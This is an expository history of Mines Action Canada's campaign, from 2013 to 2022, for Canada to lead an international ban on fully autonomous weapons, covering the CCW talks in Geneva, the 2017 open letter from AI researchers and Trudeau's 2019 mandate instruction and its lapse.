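# Mines Action Canada's campaign for Canada to lead a ban on killer robots

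## Who Mines Action Canada is and what it asked of Ottawa before 2017

Mines Action Canada is a small disarmament group in Ottawa. Since 2013 it has pressed the Canadian government to ban autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, and to lead other countries to a treaty against them. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots, and UN diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group grew out of the movement against landmines and based its case on Canada's role in it. Canada had led other governments to a landmine ban in 1997. In *2016* (2016), a blog post about what a newly elected government ought to do, Mines Action Canada wrote that the country could "take a leadership role" again.

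### From landmines to killer robots

Canadian non-governmental organisations formed Mines Action Canada in late 1994 to draw public attention to the harm done by anti-personnel mines. According to Science for Peace, in *The Mines Action Coalition* (1996), it had one part-time coordinator and charged each organisation $200 for a vote. The coalition urged Ottawa to call for a worldwide ban and, in the meantime, to stop producing and exporting mines. It mailed information to every member of Parliament, and the foreign ministry reported that landmines had become one of the top three concerns in letters from the public. On 17 January 1996 the foreign and defence ministers declared a unilateral moratorium on producing, exporting and using the mines. Science for Peace, which sympathised with the coalition, gave it some credit for the foreign minister's support for a ban.

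Paul Hannon ran Mines Action Canada for 25 years and was its main public voice on killer robots before 2017. Erin Hunt, who had started as a youth volunteer in 2003, became co-director in January 2023 and took over when Hannon retired that summer, under a succession plan that Mines Action Canada (2023) announced at the start of the year. Mines Action Canada lists three staff, including Hunt.

Mines Action Canada's accounts make it look larger than it is. The group spent about $2.5 million in the year to March 2025, according to its *Biennial Report*, but $1.83 million of that was listed under Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign. That sum is large because Mines Action Canada managed the campaign's money and staffing until the campaign set up an independent secretariat in Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. Across all the weapons it works on, the group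 spent about $203,000 on personnel and about $15,000 on advocacy.

Mines Action Canada took on that administrative job as one of the campaign's founders. Representatives of seven organisations created the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. Mines Action Canada sat on the first nine-member steering committee, and Hannon was the campaign's treasurer. The group still held one of nine seats when Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counted 274 member organisations in 71 countries.

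Mines Action Canada is a Canadian co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, but not the campaign's only Canadian member. The campaign's *Member organisations* list also includes Engineers Without Borders Canada, Canadian Voice of Women for Peace and Manitobans Against Indiscriminate Weapons. In Canada, Mines Action Canada also works with other disarmament organisations, including the peace group Project Ploughshares.

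### What the weapons are, and the case against them

Governments have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for Canadian parliamentarians, Shapiro (2019) sorted weapons by the human operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person to authorise each use of force, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". A supervised weapon acts alone while a person watches and can stop it ("on the loop"). A fully autonomous weapon has no contact with its operator after launch ("out of the loop"). An ordinary armed drone, which a pilot flies remotely, is not autonomous on this scale.

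Some weapons already on sale are close to fully autonomous. Israel's Harpy circles over a chosen area, then finds and attacks enemy radars without human intervention. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, can identify human targets, but an operator must enter a password before it fires. Whether a fully autonomous weapon exists depends on the definition. The US Department of Defense counts any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the term for machines able to understand "higher-level intent", and said that none existed. A government that adopts the British definition could support a ban without giving up any of its existing weapons.

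*Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), the launch statement that Mines Action Canada published, set out the campaigners' objections. International humanitarian law, the laws of war, requires soldiers to tell civilians from combatants and to avoid harm to civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Campaigners argued that machines lack the judgment and grasp of context that both duties demand. They also saw a gap in accountability, because if a robot kills unlawfully, the blame might fall on the commander, the programmer or the maker of some component, and quite possibly on nobody. They feared an arms race, and they thought leaders who risked fewer of their own soldiers would go to war more readily. Their underlying moral claim was that people should not delegate the decision to kill to a machine.

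There are serious arguments against a ban. Machines do not tire or attack out of fear, anger or revenge. In 2018 the United States argued at the UN that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to bystanders. Shapiro cites a 1988 incident in which an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the commanding officer overruled the ship's computer, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

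In a 2015 essay, Andrew Luth, a research associate at Mines Action Canada, tried to answer the argument that autonomous weapons would save lives. He argued that militaries would need to oversee these weapons remotely anyway, so leaving the final approval to a person would put no soldier in extra danger. This works only where the radio link holds and there is time to decide, and militaries want autonomy largely for situations where one of these conditions fails. It also does not address the claim about accuracy, an empirical question that better technology could settle in the machines' favour. The moral objection does not depend on accuracy, because even a very accurate machine would still be choosing whom to kill.

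Campaigners therefore settled on "meaningful human control" as their standard, which requires a person to understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. Critics in Geneva complained that the phrase was vague and had no legal standing. Michael Binnington, another research associate, replied that a purely legal test might allow killer robots wherever no civilians were present, such as in outer space, and that such a precedent would be hard to limit.

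### The consensus forum and the Ottawa model

The forum in Geneva is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapons. States held informal expert meetings there on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which has held the formal talks since 2017.

The CCW's members decide by consensus, so in practice a proposal passes only if no state objects. A government that dislikes the idea of a treaty can stall progress on its own by withholding its agreement from a mandate to negotiate or from a sentence in a final report. Amnesty International Canada's *Public opposition to killer robots grows while states continue to drag their feet* reports that in November 2018 Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States indicated they would not support negotiations on a new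 treaty, and that a minority of states used the consensus rule to block progress. The rule does have the advantage of keeping the countries most likely to build the weapons in the talks, since a treaty without them would leave the main arsenals untouched.

Canada had led an effort to ban a weapon before. By the 1990s armies had left millions of anti-personnel mines in more than 55 countries, keeping farmers from their fields and villagers from water, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Land Mines* entry. States reviewing the CCW in 1995 and 1996 tightened its rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. So in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW and return to Ottawa within about a year to sign it. Representatives of 122 countries signed on 3 December 1997, according to Hannon's *The Legacy of the Fight to Ban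 Landmines and Cluster Munitions*. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Norway led a similar effort to ban cluster munitions, and 94 countries signed that treaty in Oslo in 2008.

Campaigners had reason to think this could happen again. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) describes civil society as the driving force behind the recent bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Several of the same organisations were now working on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch was one of them, so it was describing its own record. Hannon also saw a likeness between landmines and autonomous weapons. In an essay for Mines Action Canada on launch day, he recalled that people had once called the landmine the "perfect soldier". The trouble began, he wrote, once someone had planted a mine and no human controlled whom it killed or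 when.

The comparison with landmines is weak on the point that mattered most to diplomats. Landmines were in wide use, survivors could testify, and clearance teams could count the mines still in the ground. Killer robots had no known victims in 2013, and campaigners were asking governments to give up a weapon based on a forecast. Hannon used this to argue for moving quickly, saying the lesson of landmines was not to wait for a global crisis. That is a good reason to act early, but it puts little public pressure on a hesitant foreign ministry. A ban on killer robots would also be much harder to verify. Inspectors can find and destroy mines, but autonomy lies mostly in software, and an update might add it to an existing remote-controlled weapon.

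Mines Action Canada had a better precedent for prevention in the CCW's Protocol IV of 1995, which prohibited blinding laser weapons before armies had used them. But states agreed to that ban by consensus, inside the CCW, and it covered a weapon with one narrow effect. States got the Ottawa Treaty by leaving the consensus forum, but it banned a weapon already in use. The campaign might need a ban that was both early and negotiated outside that forum.

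It also needed a government to take the role Canada had taken in 1996. Days before the launch, a campaign member told Inter Press Service that it was too early to say which governments would champion the issue (*Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines*, 2013).

### The requests, 2013 to 2016

At its London launch, the campaign called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws. "The time to act on killer robots is now", Hannon said. In November, Human Rights Watch (2013) listed Canada among 34 governments that since May had made their first public statements on these weapons. Making a statement did not mean backing a ban; the 34 also included China, France and Russia.

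In late April 2014 the campaign went to Parliament Hill. Hannon asked Canada to take the lead, as it had on landmines, but said his group did not oppose military robots for non-combat work such as transport. He had no evidence that any Canadian company was building autonomous weapons, and the Department of National Defence had given assurances that it had contracted no research on them. A ban would therefore have required Canada to give up little at the time. The Conservative government offered no direct reaction, and only Liberal and New Democratic members came to the campaign's private breakfast, as Global News reported in *Stop killer war machines*. The government's reluctance extended to other arms agreements, as it had not signed the Arms Trade Treaty or ratified the cluster munitions convention.

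Mines Action Canada campaigned publicly through a petition, *Keep Killer Robots Fiction*. It asked Ottawa to ban at once the building and fielding of fully autonomous weapons in Canada, and to support efforts towards a pre-emptive global ban. Canada could have met the first demand without an international agreement, much as it had declared its own landmine moratorium nearly two years before the landmine treaty. The petition took years to collect 413 signatures, the latest in February 2023, against a goal of 1,000. That was too few to explain whatever influence the group had in Ottawa.

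Mines Action Canada put more effort into the talks in Geneva. At the CCW meeting of April 2015, it gave delegates a memo on the lessons of the laser ban and another arguing that armed robots could damage public trust in useful civilian ones. Hannon used part of his closing statement on 17 April to defend soldiers. He felt some speakers had underestimated the training, experience and morality that men and women in uniform bring to a decision, and he did not believe an algorithm could replicate these qualities. He asked states to set up a formal expert group for the following year. They chose a third informal meeting instead and did not create the group until the end of 2016.

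### Ottawa's position by mid-2017

The Liberal Party, then in opposition, answered the campaign in writing before the October 2015 election. The party acknowledged that autonomous weapons raised "new and serious ethical questions" and promised to work with experts and civil society so that Canada would develop "appropriate policies to address the use and proliferation of autonomous weapon systems". The answer contained no commitment to a ban, in Canada or abroad.

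After the Liberals won the election, Mines Action Canada noted in January 2016 that the new government had yet to share a national policy and reminded it that it was now responsible for "appropriate policies". The group added that Canadian academics, companies and charities had already taken a lead, and that states could open treaty negotiations by the end of the year. The government took no position on a ban in 2016 or 2017.

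In June 2017, one sentence in the new defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, promised that the Canadian Armed Forces would keep "appropriate human involvement" whenever they used a capability able to kill. This commitment ruled out some imaginable weapons, but it applied only to Canada's own forces and had no force in law. The government did not explain how much involvement would be appropriate or at what stage. The phrase covers an officer who approves each target and, arguably, one who switches a weapon on and leaves. It also resembled the wording of an American directive, which Shapiro quotes, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States kept that rule and opposed a ban.

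## The 2017 letter from AI researchers and the pressure that followed

On 6 November 2017, a week before the Group of Governmental Experts first met in Geneva, prominent AI researchers published an open letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, dated 2 November. In *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) urged him to back a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and to work with other states on a treaty. Mines Action Canada had sought much the same things since 2013.

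### The researchers' letter

Five people wrote the letter. Ian Kerr held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa. The other four were AI scientists: Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton at Google and the Vector Institute, Rich Sutton at the University of Alberta and Doina Precup at McGill University. These five, rather than Mines Action Canada, led the appeal, but Kerr already knew the campaign. A reporter had quoted him alongside Hannon in The Canadian Press' *Keep autonomous killing machines off the battlefield, activist group says*, a story about an earlier event on Parliament Hill. In March 2017 he told a meeting of Senate Liberals that the AI behind "engines of creation" could also power "engines of destruction" (Lethbridge News Now, 2017).

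More than 200 researchers signed the letter. The Independent's *‘Killer robots’ that can decide whether people live or die* gives the number as 216, while Wareham (2018), the international campaign's coordinator, put it at more than 135 in *Report on Activities*. The list later passed 650 names, but that total is not a count of AI experts, because the University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* invited all Canadians to sign.

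The researchers asked Canada to announce its support for a ban at the CCW meeting that month and to commit to working with others on a new international agreement. Canada would have been the 20th state to announce its support. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, listed the first 19 in The Conversation. They included Pakistan, Egypt, Mexico and the Holy See but no member of NATO, so Canada would have been the first NATO member to back a ban.

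The researchers made a moral case for a ban, writing that weapons that take meaningful human control out of judging targets and using lethal force "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line". In the material for journalists, Kerr said that it made no difference which side built or used such weapons, and that "efficacy" alone could never justify playing Russian roulette with other people's lives. His point about efficacy answered those who expected machines to shoot more accurately than soldiers. Walsh, by contrast, worried most about "stupid AI", meaning current systems that would make these decisions badly, and only in the longer term about capable weapons upsetting the balance of power.

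The line is less clear in practice than the researchers suggested, because they did not define meaningful human control. Someone who launches a radar-hunting Harpy has decided what kind of object it may destroy but has not judged the particular radar it hits, and the letter has no test for whether that is enough control. The letter's heading refers to the "weaponization" of AI, which is much broader than what the researchers requested. The ban they described would still have allowed an armed drone that uses AI to navigate while a person chooses and approves each target.

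The researchers also warned that autonomous weapons would allow wars to be fought on a greater scale than ever and faster than humans can comprehend. They offered the government their expertise and told Trudeau that Canada's reputation as a leader in AI depended on attending to the ethics as well as the technology. This probably influenced the government more than a petition could have. The government had put $125 million into AI research and was trying to turn that research, and the fame of Bengio and Hinton, into economic growth.

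The researchers cited the landmine ban as a precedent. They wrote that Canada could "reclaim its position of moral leadership" by acting, and reminded Trudeau that his father had first brought Lloyd Axworthy into the cabinet. Axworthy had secured the landmine treaty by negotiating outside the CCW, but the researchers did not propose doing the same. They welcomed the CCW's new expert group and asked Canada to make its announcement there.

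Walsh had organised a parallel letter, with 122 signatories, to the Australian prime minister. The two groups published their letters on the same day and used much of the same wording.

### What Mines Action Canada did with it

Mines Action Canada publicly welcomed the letter. Hannon said that Canada should "clearly" become the 20th country to call for a ban and "lead a process" to keep the weapons off the battlefield. The researchers had asked Canada to take a leading position and work with other states, but Hannon wanted Canada to run the effort, as it had for landmines.

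He made the connection to the landmine method himself in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017), a newsletter for delegates in Geneva. He wrote that laws and decisions in a few countries had led to the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions after the CCW failed to act. He described the Canadian and Australian letters as the first to ask national leaders both to support a ban and to work with other governments to achieve it. He also argued that people whose careers depended on AI were evidently not worried that a ban would harm the technology's civilian uses.

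Erin Hunt made that argument to delegates on 15 November. Hunt (2017) quoted the "moral line" sentence and told them that copies of the letter were at the back of the room. Addressing governments that had feared damage to AI research more broadly, she said that concerns about the possible negative effects of a ban were "misplaced". She also challenged states that considered national legal reviews of new weapons sufficient, asking how such a review would detect bias in a weapon's training data or remain valid for a system that kept learning afterwards.

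Mines Action Canada had already made the point about civilian research at the CCW's review conference in December 2016, where it cited a Canadian robotics expert who said that the decision to kill or not to kill had no civilian equivalent. The group concluded that a ban would have "no impact" on research funding for AI. After the letter, Hunt could cite more than 200 researchers in support of the claim instead of one.

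### Would a ban hurt civilian research?

The signatures are good evidence that many AI researchers were willing to accept a ban, but weaker evidence that a ban would do no harm. The signatories were self-selected, and nobody had surveyed the researchers who did not sign. The signatories also did not discuss how a ban would affect civilian research. They condemned one use of AI and said they wanted to promote beneficial ones, and Hannon and Hunt inferred from this that a ban would do no harm.

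The argument from 2016 also has a gap. Software that finds, recognises and follows an object is useful in cars and rescue robots as well as weapons, even if it may be true that no civilian product needs to decide whether to kill. A treaty that prohibited only the finished weapon would probably not affect civilian work on this software, but export controls or inspections might. Two of the experts invited to the November talks said that states could verify a ban much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention, with help from industry. Under that convention, inspectors visit civilian chemical plants, which is a manageable burden for companies.

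Other evidence helped Hunt's case more than the number of signatures did. According to Wareham, the panellists on technology generally seemed to agree that a ban would not interfere with other uses, and Sean Legassick of Google's AI company DeepMind confirmed his employer's support for one. In April 2018 Hannon (2018) pointed to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which he said had kept the weapon out of war without limiting other laser technology, including military uses. This was evidence from an existing ban, but a laser built to blind people is easier to separate from other lasers than a weapon's targeting software is from other software. The fear that a ban would seriously damage research looks exaggerated, though nobody could be sure before there was a treaty text to examine.

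*One coin, two sides* (Pytlak, 2018) records that several governments at the same April meeting still insisted that the talks should not curtail civilian uses of AI, and that South Korea and India stressed what the technology could do for economic and social development. By March 2019 Hannon was using this concern to argue for a treaty. He told delegates that a treaty would protect useful research from the stigma of killer robots, according to a statement published by Mines Action Canada.

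### Waiting for an answer

Canada did not become the 20th state to back a ban. Brazil and Iraq called for one on 13 November 2017, the first day of the Geneva meeting, and Uganda followed on the 17th, bringing the total to 22. The researchers had given the government very little time, and a new position by mid-November was unlikely. Only weeks earlier, Canadian diplomats had said at the UN General Assembly that Canada would take part in the talks and that the international community needed a "deeper understanding" of the issues (Global Affairs Canada, 2017). The researchers' second request, that Canada work on a treaty, had no such deadline.

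Canada's G7 presidency in 2018 gave campaigners another opening. G7 employment and innovation ministers met in Montreal in late March to discuss AI and economic growth. Hannon urged Trudeau to use the presidency to push for a treaty, according to *Liberals urged to tackle killer robots at G7*, a Canadian Press report carried by iNFOnews. He also wanted Canada to develop a national policy with experts and all the relevant departments. He said Canada was "still seen as an honest broker". The report also mentioned the researchers' letter and said Trudeau's office did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

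The G7 was a poor place to find allies for a ban because none of its members was among the 22 states supporting one, and the United States and Britain openly opposed it. Hannon could still hope to get the subject onto the agenda. The ministers endorsed "efforts to prevent the misuse of AI applications that could cause harm" in a long paragraph about building trust in AI that did not mention weapons. Two weeks later, Hannon quoted the phrase to the delegates in Geneva and told them that the Canadian experts were "still waiting for a response" from their government.

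The Australian researchers had received a reply by then. On 1 March 2018, Foreign Minister Julie Bishop wrote to Walsh and his co-signatories that a ban would be "premature", according to Human Rights Watch. Her letter rejected their request but gave them a position to argue against. Researchers in Belgium had also published a letter. In July the Belgian parliament adopted a resolution endorsing a ban on the use of killer robots, though the letter may not have influenced the vote.

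In a written parliamentary question of 1 June 2018, Kennedy Stewart, a New Democrat MP from British Columbia, asked when the Prime Minister would respond to the letter (openparliament.ca, 2018). He also asked whether the government was working on a national policy, given that it had announced nothing beyond "a single sentence" in its 2017 defence policy, and when it would consult Parliament. Finally, he asked what the government was doing to ensure that nobody used Canadian AI to develop autonomous weapons, at home or abroad.

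The last part went beyond the letter. A promise about Canada's own forces would not stop a Canadian company from selling targeting software to a foreign army, or a foreign company from building on research published in Montreal. The House treated the question as an order for return, which means the government tables its answer as a document, so Hansard, the record of debates, contains Stewart's question but no reply. Stewart had left Parliament by mid-September, when the Speaker began the process of filling his seat (House of Commons, 2018).

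Other groups had the same complaint about the defence policy. Project Ploughshares' *More clarity on Canada’s views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed* notes that Canada was the first country to publish a national AI strategy, but that officials had largely left military uses out of their discussions.

### Canada's position in Geneva, 2017 to 2019

Canada attended every CCW meeting on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2019 but never supported a new treaty at any of them. In April 2015, its Conservative government said Canada had "no plans to ever acquire" such weapons. The speakers' log in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017) shows that Canada's delegate spoke for about three minutes on 15 November 2017, less than two hours before Hunt. Wareham's account of that week does not include Canada among the states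 calling for a ban or those opposing one.

In April 2018 the Canadian delegation stressed the importance of including more women in disarmament talks and raised compliance with human rights law. These were serious points, but they did not bring a treaty closer. At that meeting Austria joined the states calling for a ban. In August Austria, Brazil and Chile took up the role Hannon wanted for Canada, proposing that the CCW begin negotiating a binding agreement to ensure meaningful human control. Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons* describes Canada as "more an observer than a participant" in the talks since 2014.

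Canadian officials gave reasons for their caution. The Government of Canada's *General exchange of views* (2019), a statement its diplomats delivered in Geneva that November, called the CCW the appropriate forum because it could balance security needs with humanitarian concerns. The diplomats supported two more years of expert talks and welcomed the guiding principles that states had agreed on. They also pressed governments to pay their dues; the CCW had cancelled its August 2017 meeting on autonomous weapons for lack of money. They said the debate should centre on compliance with international humanitarian law, including each state's duty to ensure that its weapons are lawful. They did not say that existing law was enough, but they did not ask for anything new.

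Hannon had replied to that kind of argument in March 2019, without naming Canada. He said a few governments had long insisted that existing law covered cluster munitions, and that some states had presumably reviewed, bought and even used those weapons before joining the treaty that banned them. He found it hard to see how law that was inadequate for a fairly simple bomb could be sufficient for an untested and unpredictable technology. The example shows that a government can approve a weapon and later renounce it, but it does not establish which rules autonomous weapons would break. Hannon asked states to agree in November to begin negotiations, "either here or elsewhere".

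In November 2019, Canada's diplomats asked for more discussion and did not mention a ban. On 13 December, Trudeau instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts to achieve one.

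## The 2019 instruction to advance a ban, and how it lapsed

Trudeau gave the instruction in a mandate letter, a public letter in which a Canadian prime minister tells a minister what to achieve. In the Office of the Prime Minister's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* (2019), he told François-Philippe Champagne, his new foreign minister, to "advance international efforts to ban" both the development and the use of fully autonomous weapons.

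The instruction bound Champagne politically but not legally, and its wording let him choose how to carry it out. Trudeau set no deadline and did not mention a treaty, a forum or funding. Champagne could have advanced international efforts by opening negotiations or, arguably, by giving a supportive speech. The task was the fifth of six under a heading about democracy, human rights, international law and press freedom. Elsewhere in the letter, Trudeau told Champagne to work with the defence minister on peacekeeping, the Arctic and troop deployments, but he named no partner for the ban, which would have affected the defence department most.

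Even so, the instruction was unusual. For many years, disarmament had not featured prominently, if at all, in letters to Canadian foreign ministers, according to *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban on autonomous weapons* (2020), an article in Project Ploughshares' magazine, The Ploughshares Monitor.

### Where the pledge came from

The Liberal Party of Canada had made the promise during the autumn election campaign. In their platform, *A Real Plan for the Middle Class*, the Liberals promised to lead in making sure that people use new technology ethically, by "developing and supporting international protocols" that would forbid anyone to develop or use fully autonomous weapons. Trudeau told Champagne that his priorities drew "heavily" on the platform, and several promises near this one in the platform also reappeared in the letter.

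The party had promised more than Trudeau asked of his minister. Developing a protocol would require the government to help write one, whereas Champagne could fulfil his instruction by advancing efforts that other governments had begun. The word "protocol" also suggests that the Liberals may already have expected to work through the CCW.

No direct evidence shows that the researchers' 2017 letter or the campaign caused the pledge. Neither the Liberal platform nor Trudeau's mandate letter mentioned them. The best clue is that the Liberals wrote of "fully autonomous weapons", as campaigners had since 2013, while Canadian diplomats spoke of "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which is close to the UN's term. But by then the campaign was not alone in using the phrase. Human Rights Watch noted that Germany's foreign minister called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in September 2018 and that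 Finland's new government adopted a similar aim in June 2019, so the Liberals could have taken the idea from the campaign or from either government.

### Mines Action Canada's tests

In January 2020 Mines Action Canada called the instruction "pretty big news". It wrote that Canada had been "waffling" for years and that other states would now look for a changed position at the UN. The group said Champagne should draw up a strategy with the ministers of defence, innovation, public safety and justice, and that his diplomats would need time and resources. It also wanted Canada to join Austria, Chile and Brazil in working actively for a ban as well as calling for one. The group thought that, with political will, a ban was possible "in the next two to three years", or by about the start of 2023.

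That timetable was optimistic, because the CCW's consensus rule had blocked the negotiations that Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018. Two or three years was realistic only if willing governments negotiated outside the CCW, as they had for landmines. The Ploughshares Monitor raised that possibility in spring 2020 and added the condition that the defence department and the armed forces be "fully supportive" of a ban.

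Mines Action Canada soon used the instruction to lobby other governments. Paul Hannon, speaking remotely from Ottawa to an expert group session, quoted it as an example of "ambitious guidance at the political level" that the CCW was not matching. He asked for a treaty, which Canada's own diplomats had not yet done. It would require meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibit weapons that by their nature raise fundamental moral or legal problems, and regulate other weapons that select and engage targets.

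He also disputed the argument that states must first agree on definitions. He pointed out that the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers does not define a laser weapon. The protocol does, however, precisely describe what it prohibits, which is a laser specifically designed to blind people permanently. States have found it much harder to describe when a person has too little control over a weapon.

### The first year

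Officials took up the instruction quickly. A government register lists a memorandum to the minister dated 12 February 2020, Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020), whose full title repeats Trudeau's wording about the ban. The register does not include the text, but the label "For Information" suggests that officials were briefing Champagne rather than asking him for a decision. The entry is evidence that the department had considered the task, but not that it had a strategy.

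Nine days later, Champagne set out Canada's foreign policy priorities in Montreal. The Ploughshares Monitor reported that he did not mention autonomous weapons or any other disarmament issue, but added that this did not necessarily mean he did not intend to act.

The pandemic disrupted the expert group's plans to meet in June and August, so it met in September instead, partly online, with 56 states taking part. Canada "remained silent" through the week, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. Germany organised online events on autonomous weapons in April and on new technologies and arms control in November. Project Ploughshares saw no "meaningful contribution" from Canada at either. The organisation wanted a ban, and what counted as "meaningful" was its own judgment, but its report of Canada's silence in September is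 a factual claim.

### What the government meant by a ban

The government changed its stated position, as Mines Action Canada had asked. Its *Commentary by Canada on the operationalization of the Guiding Principles* (2022), written for the expert group, argued that no one could use fully autonomous weapons in compliance with international humanitarian law, and that Canada was therefore "committed to advancing international efforts to ban their development and use". But it ended by calling for more discussion in the CCW "before calling for a particular outcome".

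The officials argued that the CCW includes major military powers and that states needed a better common understanding before they could agree on rules. They also believed that a high level of autonomy might in some cases make force more precise and help commanders obey the law, provided people kept a "determinant role". They wanted states to remain free to research autonomy for both military and civilian purposes.

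Like Canada, Germany promised a ban but was cautious about a treaty. It had organised meetings, but Human Rights Watch noted in August 2020 that German officials had not supported proposals to open treaty negotiations, even though the country's last two coalition agreements contained a commitment to work towards a ban.

Canada's definitions narrowed the promise further. Officials defined fully autonomous weapons, lethal or not, as those that would leave no room for appropriate human involvement. They treated lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of the Geneva talks, as a separate category that "would be less than fully autonomous". On that reading, the ban Canada had promised would not cover much of what diplomats were discussing there.

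How much the ban would leave out depends on what counts as appropriate human involvement. The officials wrote that it would include human judgment in research, procurement, testing, training, target selection, weapons release and reviews after an attack, but did not explain whether a person had to be involved at every stage. Canada's ban might cover Israel's radar-hunting Harpy if a person must select each target, but not if judgment at the earlier stages is enough. The officials leaned towards the stricter reading, without settling the question, when they objected that fully autonomous weapons would remove people from "part of their life cycle" and make responsibility hard to trace. The Government of Canada repeated this objection in 2024.

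### From Champagne to Garneau to Joly

Marc Garneau replaced Champagne in January 2021. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021) lists six new priorities for him, none of which is autonomous weapons. But Trudeau wrote that nothing in the letter replaced earlier commitments, and he told Garneau to deliver those of 2019, so Garneau inherited the instruction to advance a ban. Project Ploughshares' *We need to restart talks on regulating autonomous weapons—now* describes the mandate as still in place under Garneau and suggests that Canada could revive the talks in the CCW or pursue the cause outside it.

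By then the CCW was approaching a decision at its five-yearly review conference, due in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) presents the choice as approving a mandate to negotiate or leaving to negotiate elsewhere. On 14 December, the second day of the conference, Hunt gave Mines Action Canada's verdict in the title of a piece, listed in the organization's *What's New* as "Still Lost in the Diplomatic Woods". Two years earlier, Mines Action Canada had warned the CCW's members in general, not Canada in particular, that they had no time to "continue wandering aimlessly through the diplomatic woods".

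The conference ended on 17 December without an agreement to negotiate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) blames major military powers for blocking what a majority of countries wanted.

One day before it ended, Trudeau sent Mélanie Joly, Garneau's successor, a mandate letter. The letter, published by the Office of the Prime Minister (2021), contains no reference to autonomous weapons and lacks the sentence that had preserved the earlier commitments for Garneau. Other items from Champagne's list survived in some form, including a Canadian centre for democracy and good governance, sanctions against human rights abusers, and the programme on women, peace and security. Trudeau was still interested in the diplomacy of technology, as he asked Joly to promote norms of behaviour in cyberspace and to position Canada as a global leader "in the digital domain".

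Trudeau did not announce that he was withdrawing the instruction. Canada could still say it opposed fully autonomous weapons, but its foreign minister no longer had a written order to act on the issue.

### The choice of March 2022

The expert group met again on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia complained that air travel restrictions were unfair to its diplomats, and the states argued over procedure for two days before continuing informally. That month Canada, the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea jointly put forward the *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), which the UN issued as a formal document in August.

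The six governments singled out weapons whose operator relies on autonomous functions to select and engage targets and has not identified a specific target before switching the weapon on. These are close to what campaigners call killer robots. The governments proposed that no state use one that was inherently indiscriminate, caused unnecessary suffering or was otherwise incapable of lawful use, but they did not propose banning the whole class. The proposal covered only weapons that international humanitarian law already forbids, and states had accepted much the same wording at the review conference.

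They specified that developers must not create a weapon for attacking civilians, or one that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm. Developers also must not design autonomous functions to carry out attacks for which no human command would be responsible. To reduce mistakes, states could limit a weapon's types of target, area and time of operation, or build in a self-destruct mechanism. They could also test weapons in realistic conditions and train operators to understand the weapons' limits.

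These are useful precautions, and some would restrict a weapon like the Harpy more tightly than a vague promise of human involvement. But the governments would only "intend" to apply them, "as appropriate", within their national systems, and any sharing of experience would be voluntary. The text does not commit them to negotiating a treaty, and it does not use Canada's phrases "fully autonomous" and "appropriate human involvement".

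Canada could instead have backed a proposal from 23 countries, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, that called for limits and other regulations on certain types of weapons, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022). The article called it "notable (and perhaps disheartening)" that Canada chose the other text. It argued that talk of good practices implied that governments had already accepted the weapons.

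There is a case for the government's choice. The United States and South Korea had refused to support treaty negotiations in 2018, and Canada was helping to get their signatures on specific precautions. The six governments also wrote that their principles did not prejudge future talks, so Canada had not ruled out a ban. But Austria was one of the three countries Mines Action Canada had wanted Canada to work with, and on the main choice of that spring, Canada sided with governments that opposed a treaty or doubted the need for one.

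Canada also did little to promote its own side's ideas. Brazil, which was chairing the talks, held informal online sessions on 26 and 27 April. The United States and South Korea spoke at them but Canada did not, and The Ploughshares Monitor reported that Canadian diplomats did not appear to be present for most of the discussion.

### Why so little happened

The pandemic caused some of the delay. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) describes how a dispute over the official status of partly online meetings helped postpone the CCW's November 2020 session at the last minute. States did not agree on a programme for 2021 until that April. Trudeau also told Garneau that fighting the pandemic had to be the top priority. But Champagne had left the subject out of his Montreal speech before the pandemic disrupted Canadian diplomacy, and online meetings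 made it easier for a small team to take part.

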